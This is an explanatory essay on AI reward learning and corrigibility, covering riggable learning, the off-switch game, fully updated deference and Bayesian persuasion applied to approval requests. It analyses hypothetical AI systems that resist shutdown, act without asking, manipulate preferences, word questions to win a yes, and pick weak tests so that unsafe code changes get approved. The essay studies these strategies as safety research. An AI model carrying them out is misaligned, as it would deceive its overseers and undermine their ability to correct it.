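A child who hears "banker" from its mother knows that either both parents say "banker" or they disagree. The average of the top two rows is exactly the banker function, so the child behaves just as it did under the original rule. But neither parent suggested that success as a doctor should count against a banker. The theorem guarantees that the agent behaves as if it were learning some fact, but not that anyone wanted the agent to learn that fact.

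### What someone would have said

An envelope can illustrate the paper's remedy. You could tell a new machine to maximize the reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The machine can't change the past, so this goal is uninfluenceable. If you instead tell it to maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own instructions and put them in. A third option is to tell it to maximize whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if you had never switched the machine on. The machine can still tamper with the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because its own note isn't evidence of what someone else would have written.

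This works for any learning process. The designers pick a fixed default policy. In each possible world, the correct reward function is the one that the original rule would have arrived at if the machine had followed the default:

P(R | world) = Σ P(history | default policy, world) × P(R | history)

The machine only has to work out what it would have learned by following the default; it doesn't have to follow it. It can do this by asking, reading a diary or thinking. In the gridworld the default was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent could skip the walk when it already knew her answer. In the chess example the default could be to leave the button alone. With that default, a machine that sees heads knows it should play to win as white, whatever it did before the toss.

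The designers have to choose the default, because somebody has to decide whose opinion counts, as with the Harrys and Gertrude. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answers would have been the correct ones, and the agents' scores would have changed. In a comment on his 2018 post about the household robot, Armstrong said he preferred the default to be the policy of a pure learner, which finds out about people's wishes but doesn't try to satisfy them. He added that the challenge would be to define such a learner.

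The machine also has to work out what would have happened. That is easier with a simple envelope over an hour than for an assistant that has managed someone's files for three years. The assistant would have to estimate what the owner would say about a folder today if they had never installed it. The owner might have different folders, a different job and different ideas about what to keep. The longer the assistant has been running, the less its best guess reflects the person actually using it.

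The paper's appendix offers a second method, which needs only algebra. After each action, the designers add a correction to the reward function that cancels any average shift the action causes. This makes any process unriggable, but it can produce the same odd reward functions as the equivalence theorem. In one example, a coin flip decides between two goals after one action, while the default action would certainly have led to the first goal. After the correction, one side of the coin gives the machine one and a half times the first goal minus half the second. The method guarantees only that the process is unriggable, so the chess player's trick may still work.

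### When people's answers depend on the machine

Armstrong and his colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious limitation, because the main attraction of learning online was that people could correct the machine later. Under the counterfactual remedy, a machine can ignore a correction that people would not have made if it had never been switched on, which may include any correction they make because of something it did.

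Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle many details in advance. If the rule is "ask a parent", they have to define "ask" and "parent" in terms the machine can apply, including whether a leading question counts as asking. The paper treats this problem as beyond its scope.

*Reward function learning* argues that methods involving human feedback are generally influenceable and riggable, because what people say depends on what the machine has done. Armstrong suggested that designers might still use such methods, accepting a little rigging in return for other benefits, and that measuring and limiting the rigging would be a good subject for research.

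He also made clear that an uninfluenceable process can be useless or harmful. A machine that never learns anything is uninfluenceable. "Find out what the adult wants and do it" meets the definition, but so do "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" and "do what the infant says".

A commenter on Armstrong's introduction to the paper pointed out another gap. If a machine's reward function measures how much its teacher smiles, and its learning process gives that function a probability of 1 whatever happens, nothing the machine does can change its goal. But it still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The definitions prevent a machine from manipulating people to change its goal, but the machine can still gain by manipulating them if the goal depends on a person's state of mind. The commenter thought the mathematical approach was probably a dead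 end without further constraints that treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment.

The most basic difficulty may be that people's wishes aren't a fixed fact for a machine to discover. In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong listed three things that happen when an AI asks someone about their preferences: the AI learns about the preferences, the person learns about them too, and the person forms new ones. He saw no clean way to separate the three. He thought people need to form new preferences because their existing ones are often contradictory or incomplete, but that a machine could manipulate people as they do this.

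Some later theory avoids the difficulty by assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that shares a person's reward but has to infer their preferences from what they do. The preferences may change from one round to the next, but the model fixes the whole sequence before the first round, so the assistant can't influence them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the AI's actions can change the person's reward function, so the same event may score differently depending on which version of the person evaluates it. Suppose an assistant persuades an owner to stop caring about old photographs and then deletes them. The earlier owner would consider this a loss, but the later one would approve. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may reward this kind of questionable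 influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about any method that aims only to satisfy people's expressed preferences, because it can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalized assistants have this weakness when they treat a user's currently inferred preferences as a fixed target.

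Experiments suggest that feedback can change even when nobody tries to change what people want. Many AI systems learn from human feedback by asking people to compare two pieces of behavior and inferring a reward function from their choices. The inference depends on an assumption about how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and Knox (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could get people to choose the way a given algorithm assumes. Every type of intervention they tried had a significant effect for at least one such assumption. They wanted to make the learned rewards more accurate, and the method may well be useful for that. But the results show that the way designers collect feedback can change it, so a system with some control over its own questions might also be able to influence the feedback it gets, for a less benign purpose.

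*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) calculates how far a system might go if it earned approval for its advice. In each round of its simplest model, a person chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, they always choose the hard task. An adviser sends one message per round, and a person who relies on it gives more approval for the same answer. Building this reliance has a downside, so how much the adviser builds depends on how much weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one.

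| Weight on the next round | Influence at which the adviser stops |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 |
| 0.99 | about 0.99 |

The person may not notice any harm. If the adviser always recommends the task they would have chosen anyway, they still get 1 per round. But the amount they are guaranteed, however the adviser behaves, has fallen to 1 minus the adviser's influence. If the adviser gets no extra approval from reliant users, it has no reason to make users reliant.

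Since the problem gets worse the more an agent values future rewards, designers could try to build systems that don't look ahead. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an agent considers only the immediate reward for each action and an overseer's approval of it. The overseer may think about long-term consequences, but the agent doesn't optimize for them. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards, whereas an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. An agent trained with MONA would therefore have no reason to spend effort today on making someone easier to persuade next week. It still has an incentive to control the approval it gets for its present action, so if that action is a question, it may gain by wording the question to get a yes.

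## Does an AI still have a reason to ask once it can predict people's wishes?

Suppose designers manage to tie a machine's goal to a fact it can't change, such as what a particular person wants today. While the machine is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to ask. This reason usually gets weaker as the machine gets better at predicting the person, and it disappears once the machine thinks a refusal is impossible. Whether that is a problem depends on how the machine became so sure, and on whether the person knows anything else the machine doesn't.

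### The off-switch game

The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). *The Off-Switch Game* addresses a worry about machines with fixed goals. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

In the game, a robot is considering an action and has three options.

1. It can act, without giving a person the chance to stop it.
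2. It can do nothing.
3. It can defer, which means proposing the action and accepting the person's decision.

Let U be the action's utility for the person, where doing nothing has utility 0. The robot tries to maximize the person's utility, but only the person knows U. Suppose for now that the person never makes mistakes, so they allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Acting is worth E[U], the robot's expected value for U. Deferring to the person is worth E[max(U, 0)], because they stop the action whenever U is negative, which gives 0 instead.

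Gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The last term is the best the robot can do alone. This is the formula for the value of information, with the person's decision as the answer. The gain can't be negative, for the same reason as in Good's theorem.

Splitting E[U] into two parts shows where the gain comes from. Let B be the expected benefit from the cases where U is positive, and let L be the expected harm from the cases where U is negative. Then E[U] = B − L, and deferring is worth B. If B is larger than L, the robot would otherwise act, so deferring gains it B − (B − L) = L. If L is larger, the robot would otherwise do nothing, so deferring gains it B. The gain is therefore the smaller of B and L, which is positive as long as the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

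All of this requires the person's decision to be connected to U. If lightning disabled the robot half the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting for it would be worth half of E[U], which is never better than the best the robot could do without waiting.

### Booking a hotel

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, illustrated it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* with an assistant that might book an expensive hotel for its user. Neth calls the assistant Rob and the user Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility for Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking's average utility is then 30. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

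Neth also considers a more confident Rob, whose range is −10 to 90. The table adds two that are more confident still.

| Rob's range for U | Chance of refusal | Book without asking | Defer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |
| 0 to 100 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If r is the chance of refusal, the gain from asking in these examples is 50r². It shrinks quickly as r falls because the bookings Alice would refuse become less bad as well as less likely. Asking involves no loss in the game, but if an interruption meant a loss of 1 for Alice, Rob should ask only when the chance of refusal was above about 14%.

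As with the folder, a rare refusal can still be valuable if it prevents enough harm. The bottom row is the only one where the gain is zero regardless of the scale of the utilities, because there Rob is certain the answer will be yes.

Rob is then indifferent between asking and booking. But if there is even a 1% chance that Alice will refuse by mistake, asking is worth 49.5 and booking is worth 50, so Rob books.

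### When people answer wrongly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases, they modeled a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The person allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

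Gain from deferring = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

A correction is a decision that overrides what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The first term offsets this loss more when the robot is more uncertain (σ²) and when the person's likelihood of approving rises faster with U (π′, the slope of π). If the robot is certain, σ² is 0 and only the loss remains. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot estimates utilities from a person's messages. In that model, if the person isn't fully rational, the robot defers only if it is uncertain.

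Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making a robot less sure than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Neth shows how few mistakes it takes to make deferring the worse option. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the booking is worth to her. Deferring is then worth (1 − ε)B − εL, and booking is worth B − L, so Rob should defer only if

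ε < L/(B + L).

When Rob's range is −10 to 90, B is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the limit on Alice's error rate is about 1.2%. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, less than the 40 from booking outright. The limit is about 31% when the range is −40 to 60, and about one wrong answer in 10,000 when it is −1 to 99.

None of this contradicts Good's theorem, because Rob has to do what Alice says. Suppose he could instead hear her answer and then decide for himself. At an error rate of 2%, a refusal would still leave a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel. Since she would gain 45 on average if she wanted it and lose only 5 if she didn't, Rob would book whatever she said, so hearing her answer would neither help nor hurt.

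The result depends on what kind of mistakes people make. In Neth's example, Alice is as likely to turn down a wonderful hotel by mistake as a slightly good one. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, with β = 2, she would answer wrongly about 2.8% of the time, and nearly all of those mistakes would occur when the choice hardly mattered. Deferring would then be worth about 40.4, so Rob should still ask. But the mistakes in Neth's example are plausible. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself, and these errors could affect important decisions too.

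Neth accepts that when people's answers are unreliable, it can sometimes be reasonable for a machine to act without them, if it starts from sensible beliefs about what people want. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the machine would always let people correct it. If deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs, the designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

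The argument shows only that the theory doesn't rule out failures to defer, not that they would be common. Neth doubts that they would be rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want. He also argues that a single failure could do serious harm. In an example from Russell's book, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is fairly sure that people would approve, and suspects that their answers are unreliable, it may go ahead without asking.

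### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot that could learn about U in other ways might prefer to avoid the switch, find out more, and decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this the basis of an objection called the *problem of fully updated deference*.

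Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a deliberately silly example. An AI has narrowed down what people want to either red paperclips or yellow staples, which it considers equally likely. Its programmers, who know what they want, reach for the off switch. Suppose that a world in which the AI fully achieves the right goal has a value of 1, and that people would achieve 0.6 by themselves.

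| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursues one goal, or half of each | 0.5 |
| Lets people switch it off | 0.6 |
| Finds out which goal is right, then pursues it | 1 |

If the choice were between the first two rows, the AI would let people switch it off. With more possible goals, it would do so even if people were far less capable, because its guess would be worth less. If there were a thousand equally likely goals and no two could be satisfied at once, a guess would be worth only 0.001. But the third row is better than either of the first two, so an AI that expects to be able to learn the answer has a reason to stay on.

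Uncertainty therefore gives the AI a reason to learn from people, but not always a reason to accept their decisions. Once it has learned all it can, it can learn nothing more from their decisions. And if it can foresee learning that much, it already has a reason to resist a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so.

Two obvious repairs don't work. If designers made the AI believe that people's behavior reveals nothing about the right goal, it would have no reason to think that people would pursue that goal after switching it off. If they instead left it with doubts that no evidence could settle, it could average over the goals it still considers possible, and would then behave as if it had a fixed goal. Russell makes the same mathematical point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, though he stresses that the averaging isn't valid while further evidence might still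 arrive. He and MIRI therefore agree about how an AI behaves once it has nothing left to learn, but disagree about how good its goal is likely to be by then.

### Accurate models and confident mistakes

In an exchange with Yudkowsky included in Alexander's post, Russell argues that an AI in the off-switch game will propose its action first unless it is certain what the person will decide, in which case it is indifferent. If its model of the person is accurate, the person would have agreed anyway, so by the game's measure they lose nothing when it doesn't ask. They might still want a say, but the game doesn't count that. If a slightly wrong model gave people 99.9% of the utility that a perfect one would, Russell thinks they would probably still be far better off than without the AI's help.

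He also replies to the paperclip example. Staying on to gather more information is itself an action that people might object to, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is certain that they won't object, it has a reason to propose this action first too.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more evidence worth collecting, and it may still be far from certain at that point. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave it with a goal very different from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did the right thing but still didn't accept correction. If the designers had made a mistake in the rule, the AI would use the faulty rule to judge their attempt to fix it.

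Russell thinks an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero at the start. That would be disastrous, because conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero. Suppose Rob considers only values from 0 to 100 possible, but the booking is really worth −20 to Alice. If she objects, Rob can only conclude that she has made a mistake, because she is wrong under every hypothesis he considers. Alexander thinks the whole dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

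Neth's arithmetic suggests that this can go wrong even if the AI gives the truth a small probability. If the AI also allows for ordinary human error, it can calculate that it should act without asking. Unlike an AI that gives the truth zero probability, it could still learn from repeated protests, but it may learn too late if the action is irreversible.

How a machine interprets people's actions also matters. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot and a person who take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes. The next block has to go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second. A standard robot assumes that the person picks at random among the positions that fit, so it expects someone who wants the second shape to choose the side half the time. If its credence in the first shape is b,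 then seeing a block placed at the side raises that credence to 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.2, for example, the robot's probability that the person wants the first shape rises only to 1/3, and the robot keeps building the second. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot becomes more confident that the second shape is right. So when b is below 1/3, someone who wants the first shape can't stop the robot from building the wrong one.

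Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a robot that assumes the person chooses blocks partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to make that clear, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. It then corrects itself immediately, even if it started out confident in the wrong shape. They prove that this works for a limited class of games in which each goal has its own distinguishing action. Critics have worried that the approach relies on people really choosing their actions to inform the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it makes the robot more responsive to people either way.

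### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A machine could know exactly what someone wants and still have a reason to ask, because the person may know facts that it doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides know what running the code would be worth in each.

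| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best plan is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant does better to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So always deferring isn't the best policy, even though the user is perfectly rational.

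The assistant can always defer without loss if the user knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found that, surprisingly, a better-informed user can get fewer questions. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant's best policy is to ask every time if the user knows only the first digit of the version, but to ask about only one of the two types of code if the user knows the whole number. The user's extra knowledge makes a better division of labor possible. Letting the assistant send a short message first can also reduce how often it asks.

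These policies are the best available under the model's utilities, so the missing questions do no harm by that measure. Their absence may matter if the utilities leave out something people care about. The model also assumes that asking does not itself reduce utility and that the game is played only once.

In the file example, the assistant's request also gives the *user* information, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from the question that the code is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can happen when people miss such a signal. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. Its human supervisor can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The grab is worth 430 to the supervisor if the shelf is sound and −840 if it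 isn't, so the supervisor expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve.

The robot can foresee this approval. Asking would use up 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead, and the stack will probably fall. (In Tong's model the robot can only act or ask. It can't cancel the grab itself.)

Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The same request would raise the supervisor's credence in a hazard from 0.3 to 1, and the supervisor would stop the robot. The robot thinks it 50% likely that the supervisor minds about hazards, so once it has detected one, it gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average by asking. Asking would be worthwhile even if that probability were only 12%.

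In this case the robot could predict the answer only because the supervisor would learn nothing from the question. Tong shows that repetition can solve the problem. The supervisor may see enough accidents to become wary, or the robot can ask even though the supervisor will approve this time. If the supervisor knows that the robot asks only about hazards, one such request is enough for the supervisor to stop the robot in all later rounds. Designers could avoid the delay by making requests rare enough to be informative, or by ensuring that people recognize a request as a warning.

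## When is a request for approval a real question?

Even when the warehouse robot could predict the reply, its request could be useful as a warning to the supervisor. A request for approval can also record a decision, let someone make the final decision, or reveal a mistake in the asker's reasoning. But some requests do none of these things and only get the asker a yes. In 2018 Armstrong and Maxwell argued about whether a machine that learns its goals would make requests of that kind.

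### The exchange between Armstrong and Maxwell

In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong warned that a machine's actions affect what people tell it. Maxwell, in the comments, thought this would be a big problem only if the machine modeled those effects, and proposed that one part of the machine should act and a separate part should learn what people value. The learning part could be a regression, a formula fitted to examples. A person would assign utilities to example situations, and the formula would estimate the utilities of others. Only the examples could change its output, just as Netflix can't recommend films based on your Blockbuster rentals without Blockbuster's data.

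The machine would ask about the situations with the highest value of information. Maxwell thought this would help people sort out their preferences without being particularly manipulative.

Armstrong thought the machine could be extremely manipulative. Suppose some series of questions would probably lead people to conclude that they want the machine to lobotomize them, keep them in drugged bliss and never change them back. According to Armstrong, those questions would have the highest value of information, so the machine would be motivated to find them.

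Maxwell replied that a question has little value of information if you already know the answer, and quoted the slogan about knowing your destination. The machine's behavior depends on its credence that people want the lobotomy.

| Machine's credence | Maxwell's verdict |
|---|---|
| Very low | Asking is worth little, and people don't want the lobotomy anyway |
| Uncertain | The machine should ask before it acts, and people should want it to |
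| Very high, though people don't want it | "We have lost" |

For Maxwell, the hard part was preventing the last case, in which the machine is confident and badly wrong.

Armstrong answered that a foreseen reply is "the entire problem" if the designers programmed the machine to ask in order to get the chosen path endorsed, rather than because it needs information. Such a machine asks because its program treats an action as right once someone has said yes.

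Maxwell had also said that if the learning part conserves expected evidence, it can never expect a series of questions to change any score on average. Armstrong pointed out that this was his own definition of an unriggable learning process. So they agreed about how a machine with that property would behave, but Maxwell assumed the property, while Armstrong was worried about machines that lack it.

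### What each of them left out

The results in Maxwell's three cases depend on the stakes as well as the credence. If the machine sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that people want the lobotomy, but thinks it would be worth 10,000 if they do, a truthful answer is worth 10. Deleting an unwanted folder is worth the same amount, so the machine may well ask.

The last case is less hopeless than Maxwell thought, for the same reason. Suppose the machine is 99% sure that people want the lobotomy, and counts a wanted one as a gain of 10 and an unwanted one as a loss of 100,000. Operating without asking has an expected loss of about 1,000, while a truthful answer is worth 9.9, so the machine has a good reason to ask. The case is hopeless only if the machine also underestimates how bad the mistake would be, or is so sure people want the lobotomy that even a possible loss of that size doesn't stop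 it from operating without asking.

Armstrong's example also omits a necessary assumption, that the questions can change what the machine is trying to learn. If the machine conditionalizes and is learning about a fixed fact, a series of questions whose result it foresees has no value of information, however dramatic the result.

Armstrong thought that an assistant's questions could influence the answers, because people discover and form preferences as they answer. Suppose an assistant asks someone whether to keep a folder of scanned letters. The owner says yes, realizes they were already attached to the letters, and also decides on the spot to keep anything handwritten from now on. If the assistant had first asked about fifty folders of junk, the same owner might have decided to delete everything older than ten years. Either answer would be sincere, and the regression would record either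 one as what the owner values.

Maxwell's separation ensures that the formula depends only on its examples, but the machine can still influence the formula by choosing which examples to ask about. Similarly, Netflix may have no record of your Blockbuster rentals, but it affects what you watch by choosing which films to show you.

Maxwell answered that the learning part needn't predict people's new preferences. It can act on its best current guess and stay open to whatever changes people make. If it also can't foresee how its questions influence people, it has no reason to choose questions for that influence. This removes one motive for manipulation, but a machine that can't foresee that a question will mislead someone also can't take care to avoid asking it. Its designers could also produce leading questions by accident, without any part of the machine planning them, if they keep whichever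 versions of the program get the most agreement.

### When the asker needs the yes

An endorsement request, made only for the expected yes, can become more valuable to the asker as its value as information falls.

In the original folder example, 80 of 100 owners said yes, and 72 of them meant it. Suppose the assistant instead asks "Shall I clear out this clutter?" and 10 of the 20 owners who would have refused say yes. Suppose also that its program counts a deletion as a success only if the owner approved it.

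| | Neutral wording | Leading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who say yes | 80 | 90 |
| Owners who say yes and want the folder gone | 72 | 72 |
| Credence that deletion is wanted, after a yes | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Value of the reply as information | 4 | 0 |
| Deletions that the program counts as successes | 80 | 90 |

With the leading wording, a yes raises the assistant's credence only to 0.80, where deleting the folder is worth no more than leaving it. An assistant trying to serve its owners should therefore prefer the neutral question, because it learns something useful from the answer, while one trying to collect approvals should prefer the leading question.

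### Persuading someone who reasons well

The owners in that example were careless, but an asker can also gain when the person being asked reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the asker is doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the case of a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge and the prosecutor both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to make the right decision and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction either way. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of the investigation honestly, but the prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses.

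Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. Out of a hundred defendants, this investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent.

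| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's credence in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 0.50 | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 defendants, although both sides know that only 30 are guilty. Nobody has lied, and the averaging rule holds, since 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.30. The rule fixes only the average of the judge's later credences, so the prosecutor can arrange for as many of them as possible to be just high enough for a conviction. When the judge acquits, her credence in guilt falls to 0, but that doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

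The investigation is useless to the judge because she makes the right decision in 70 cases out of a hundred, the same number as if she acquitted everyone.

In general, if someone has credence p and agrees only at credence t or higher, an asker limited to honest evidence can get agreement at most p/t of the time. Here that is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. The earlier limit on how often someone who starts at 0.5 can reach 0.95 follows from the same reasoning.

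*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies this framework to an AI that knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions and informs a person who has to guess them. The person wants to guess correctly, while the AI wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the questions are independent, the AI's best policy leaves the person guessing no better than with no information. If they are linked, the person may do better, but by at most 50%. In one example with six linked questions, the person makes about 26% more correct guesses.

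Their AI gives information and doesn't ask for permission, so applying the result to approval requests is an extrapolation. Still, the two situations can be very similar. Suppose a coding agent has written 90 changes to a program, of which 54 are safe. The owner can't tell which, so the owner has a credence of 0.60 that any given change is safe. A safe change is worth 1 and an unsafe one is worth −9, so the owner approves a change only if that credence is at least 0.90. The agent chooses which tests to run before it asks, and reports the results honestly.

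If the tests caught every unsafe change, the owner would approve the 54 safe changes and gain 54. An agent rewarded for each approval would do better with tests that let 6 of the 36 unsafe changes through. Then 60 changes pass, and 90% of them are safe, which is just enough for the owner to approve them all. The owner gains 54 from the safe changes and loses 54 from the 6 unsafe ones, so testing and asking is worth nothing to the owner.

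If the owner would approve without any tests, the agent has no reason to run one that might fail. Similarly, the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model gains nothing by giving evidence to a judge who would convict without it. This may matter for AI agents, since people grant most of the approval requests they get from these agents.

The limit on approvals also assumes that the owner knows how thorough the tests are. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) say in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. An agent could exploit an owner who assumes this by running only tests that every change will pass, and the owner would then approve all 90 changes. The owner expects 60% of changes to pass and so sees no predictable rise in credence, but the agent, like the friend who made the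 coin, knows that the credence will rise every time.

In an online discussion also called *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist suggested using the model to study learning from persuasive AI. One reply was that designers choose the AI's reward and could penalize it for withholding information, so the bigger challenge would be getting it to tell the truth, which the model assumes. Another was that a real AI might keep the judge from reasoning correctly. For both reasons, the figures above could understate how much approval a real system would get.

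*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper about AI systems that promise to follow instructions and then don't, makes the stronger claim that training on people's ratings turns a model's words into a persuasion signal. It argues that this training rewards text that makes users believe the model has complied. This account of the incentive is plausible, but Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report honestly, while a reward for pleasing text doesn't require the text to be true.

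### Questions with known answers

Philosophers who study *speech acts*, the things people do by speaking, have also asked what makes a question genuine. Many accept the rule that you should inquire about something only if you don't know the answer. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, notes that someone who notices you breaking this rule can object, "Why do you ask?! You know the answer!" A user tired of an agent's prompts might make the same objection.

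But the rule doesn't apply to every kind of question. Gaszczyk argues that exam questions have their own rule, under which the asker must have access to the answer and must not yet *officially* know whether the other person knows it. Even if a pupil has told the teacher in class when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the teacher still has to ask in the exam, because only the exam answer goes on the record.

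A *rhetorical* question doesn't aim to get an answer. Flamini (2026), in *On asking*, argues that this separates rhetorical questions from real ones, drawing on Lani Watson's survey of thousands of people about everyday scenes. In one scene, Sarah looks out at another wet morning and exclaims, "Will it ever stop raining?" Only 35% of people said there was a question. In another, she asks a rude colleague what he thought of a suggestion made at last week's meeting, knowing that he missed the meeting and hasn't read the minutes. She learns nothing from him, but 62% said there was a question. On Flamini's account, she really is asking, because she is trying to make him answer.

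By that standard, a prompt that waits for a reply is a real question even if the agent is sure what the reply will be. A message such as "Deleting this folder now, OK?" is rhetorical if the agent goes ahead before anyone can respond.

Flamini adds a separate condition for *sincerity*. A sincere asker either wants an answer to something they are wondering about or wants to make other people wonder about it. The warehouse robot's request could meet the second part, because it might make the supervisor wonder about the shelf. An endorsement request meets neither part if it is worded so that nobody will stop to think.

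Requests for permission also differ from requests for information because they call for a decision. An assistant that knows a folder's owner well may already know the answer to "Do you want this folder?", which is a matter of fact. But if the owner says yes to "May I delete this folder?", that answer creates a permission that didn't exist before. The assistant can therefore predict the yes perfectly and still not have permission.

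### A predicted yes is not permission

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar point about John Rawls's theory of justice, in which fair principles are those that people would agree to if they didn't know their own talents or position in society. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all," so it doesn't bind people who never agreed to it.

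Suppose you own a painting and don't know that it is valuable. On Monday you would have sold it for $100, but nobody asked. On Tuesday you find out what it is worth. It would be unfair for a court to make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that you would have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin allowed that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds someone unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think this person would agree to a transfusion, that helps justify giving one. The patient has lost nothing by not being asked, since they would have said yes at the time.

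The prediction that the patient would have agreed seems to give the doctor a reason beyond the patient's wish to live, which is already a reason to give the transfusion. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, supports this with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions. Both patients are silent and would benefit equally from surviving, but it seems to matter that the second would have refused. This matters even if the doctor doesn't know why either patient would have agreed or refused.

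Enoch explains the conflicting intuitions by separating two reasons for getting someone's consent. One is to avoid treating people in ways that go against their deepest commitments, which he calls *nonalienation*, and a good prediction can be enough for that. The other is *sovereignty*, a person's right to have the last say about certain things. Here even a correct prediction of what someone would decide can't replace their actual decision. If Enoch's daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health, she doesn't threaten any deep commitment of his, but how much salt he eats is still up to him.

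An assistant can reasonably use its predictions of the owner's answers to choose which folders to rescue from a failing disk when the owner is out of reach. But if the owner is at the keyboard, even a 99.9% chance that they would say yes doesn't give the assistant their permission.

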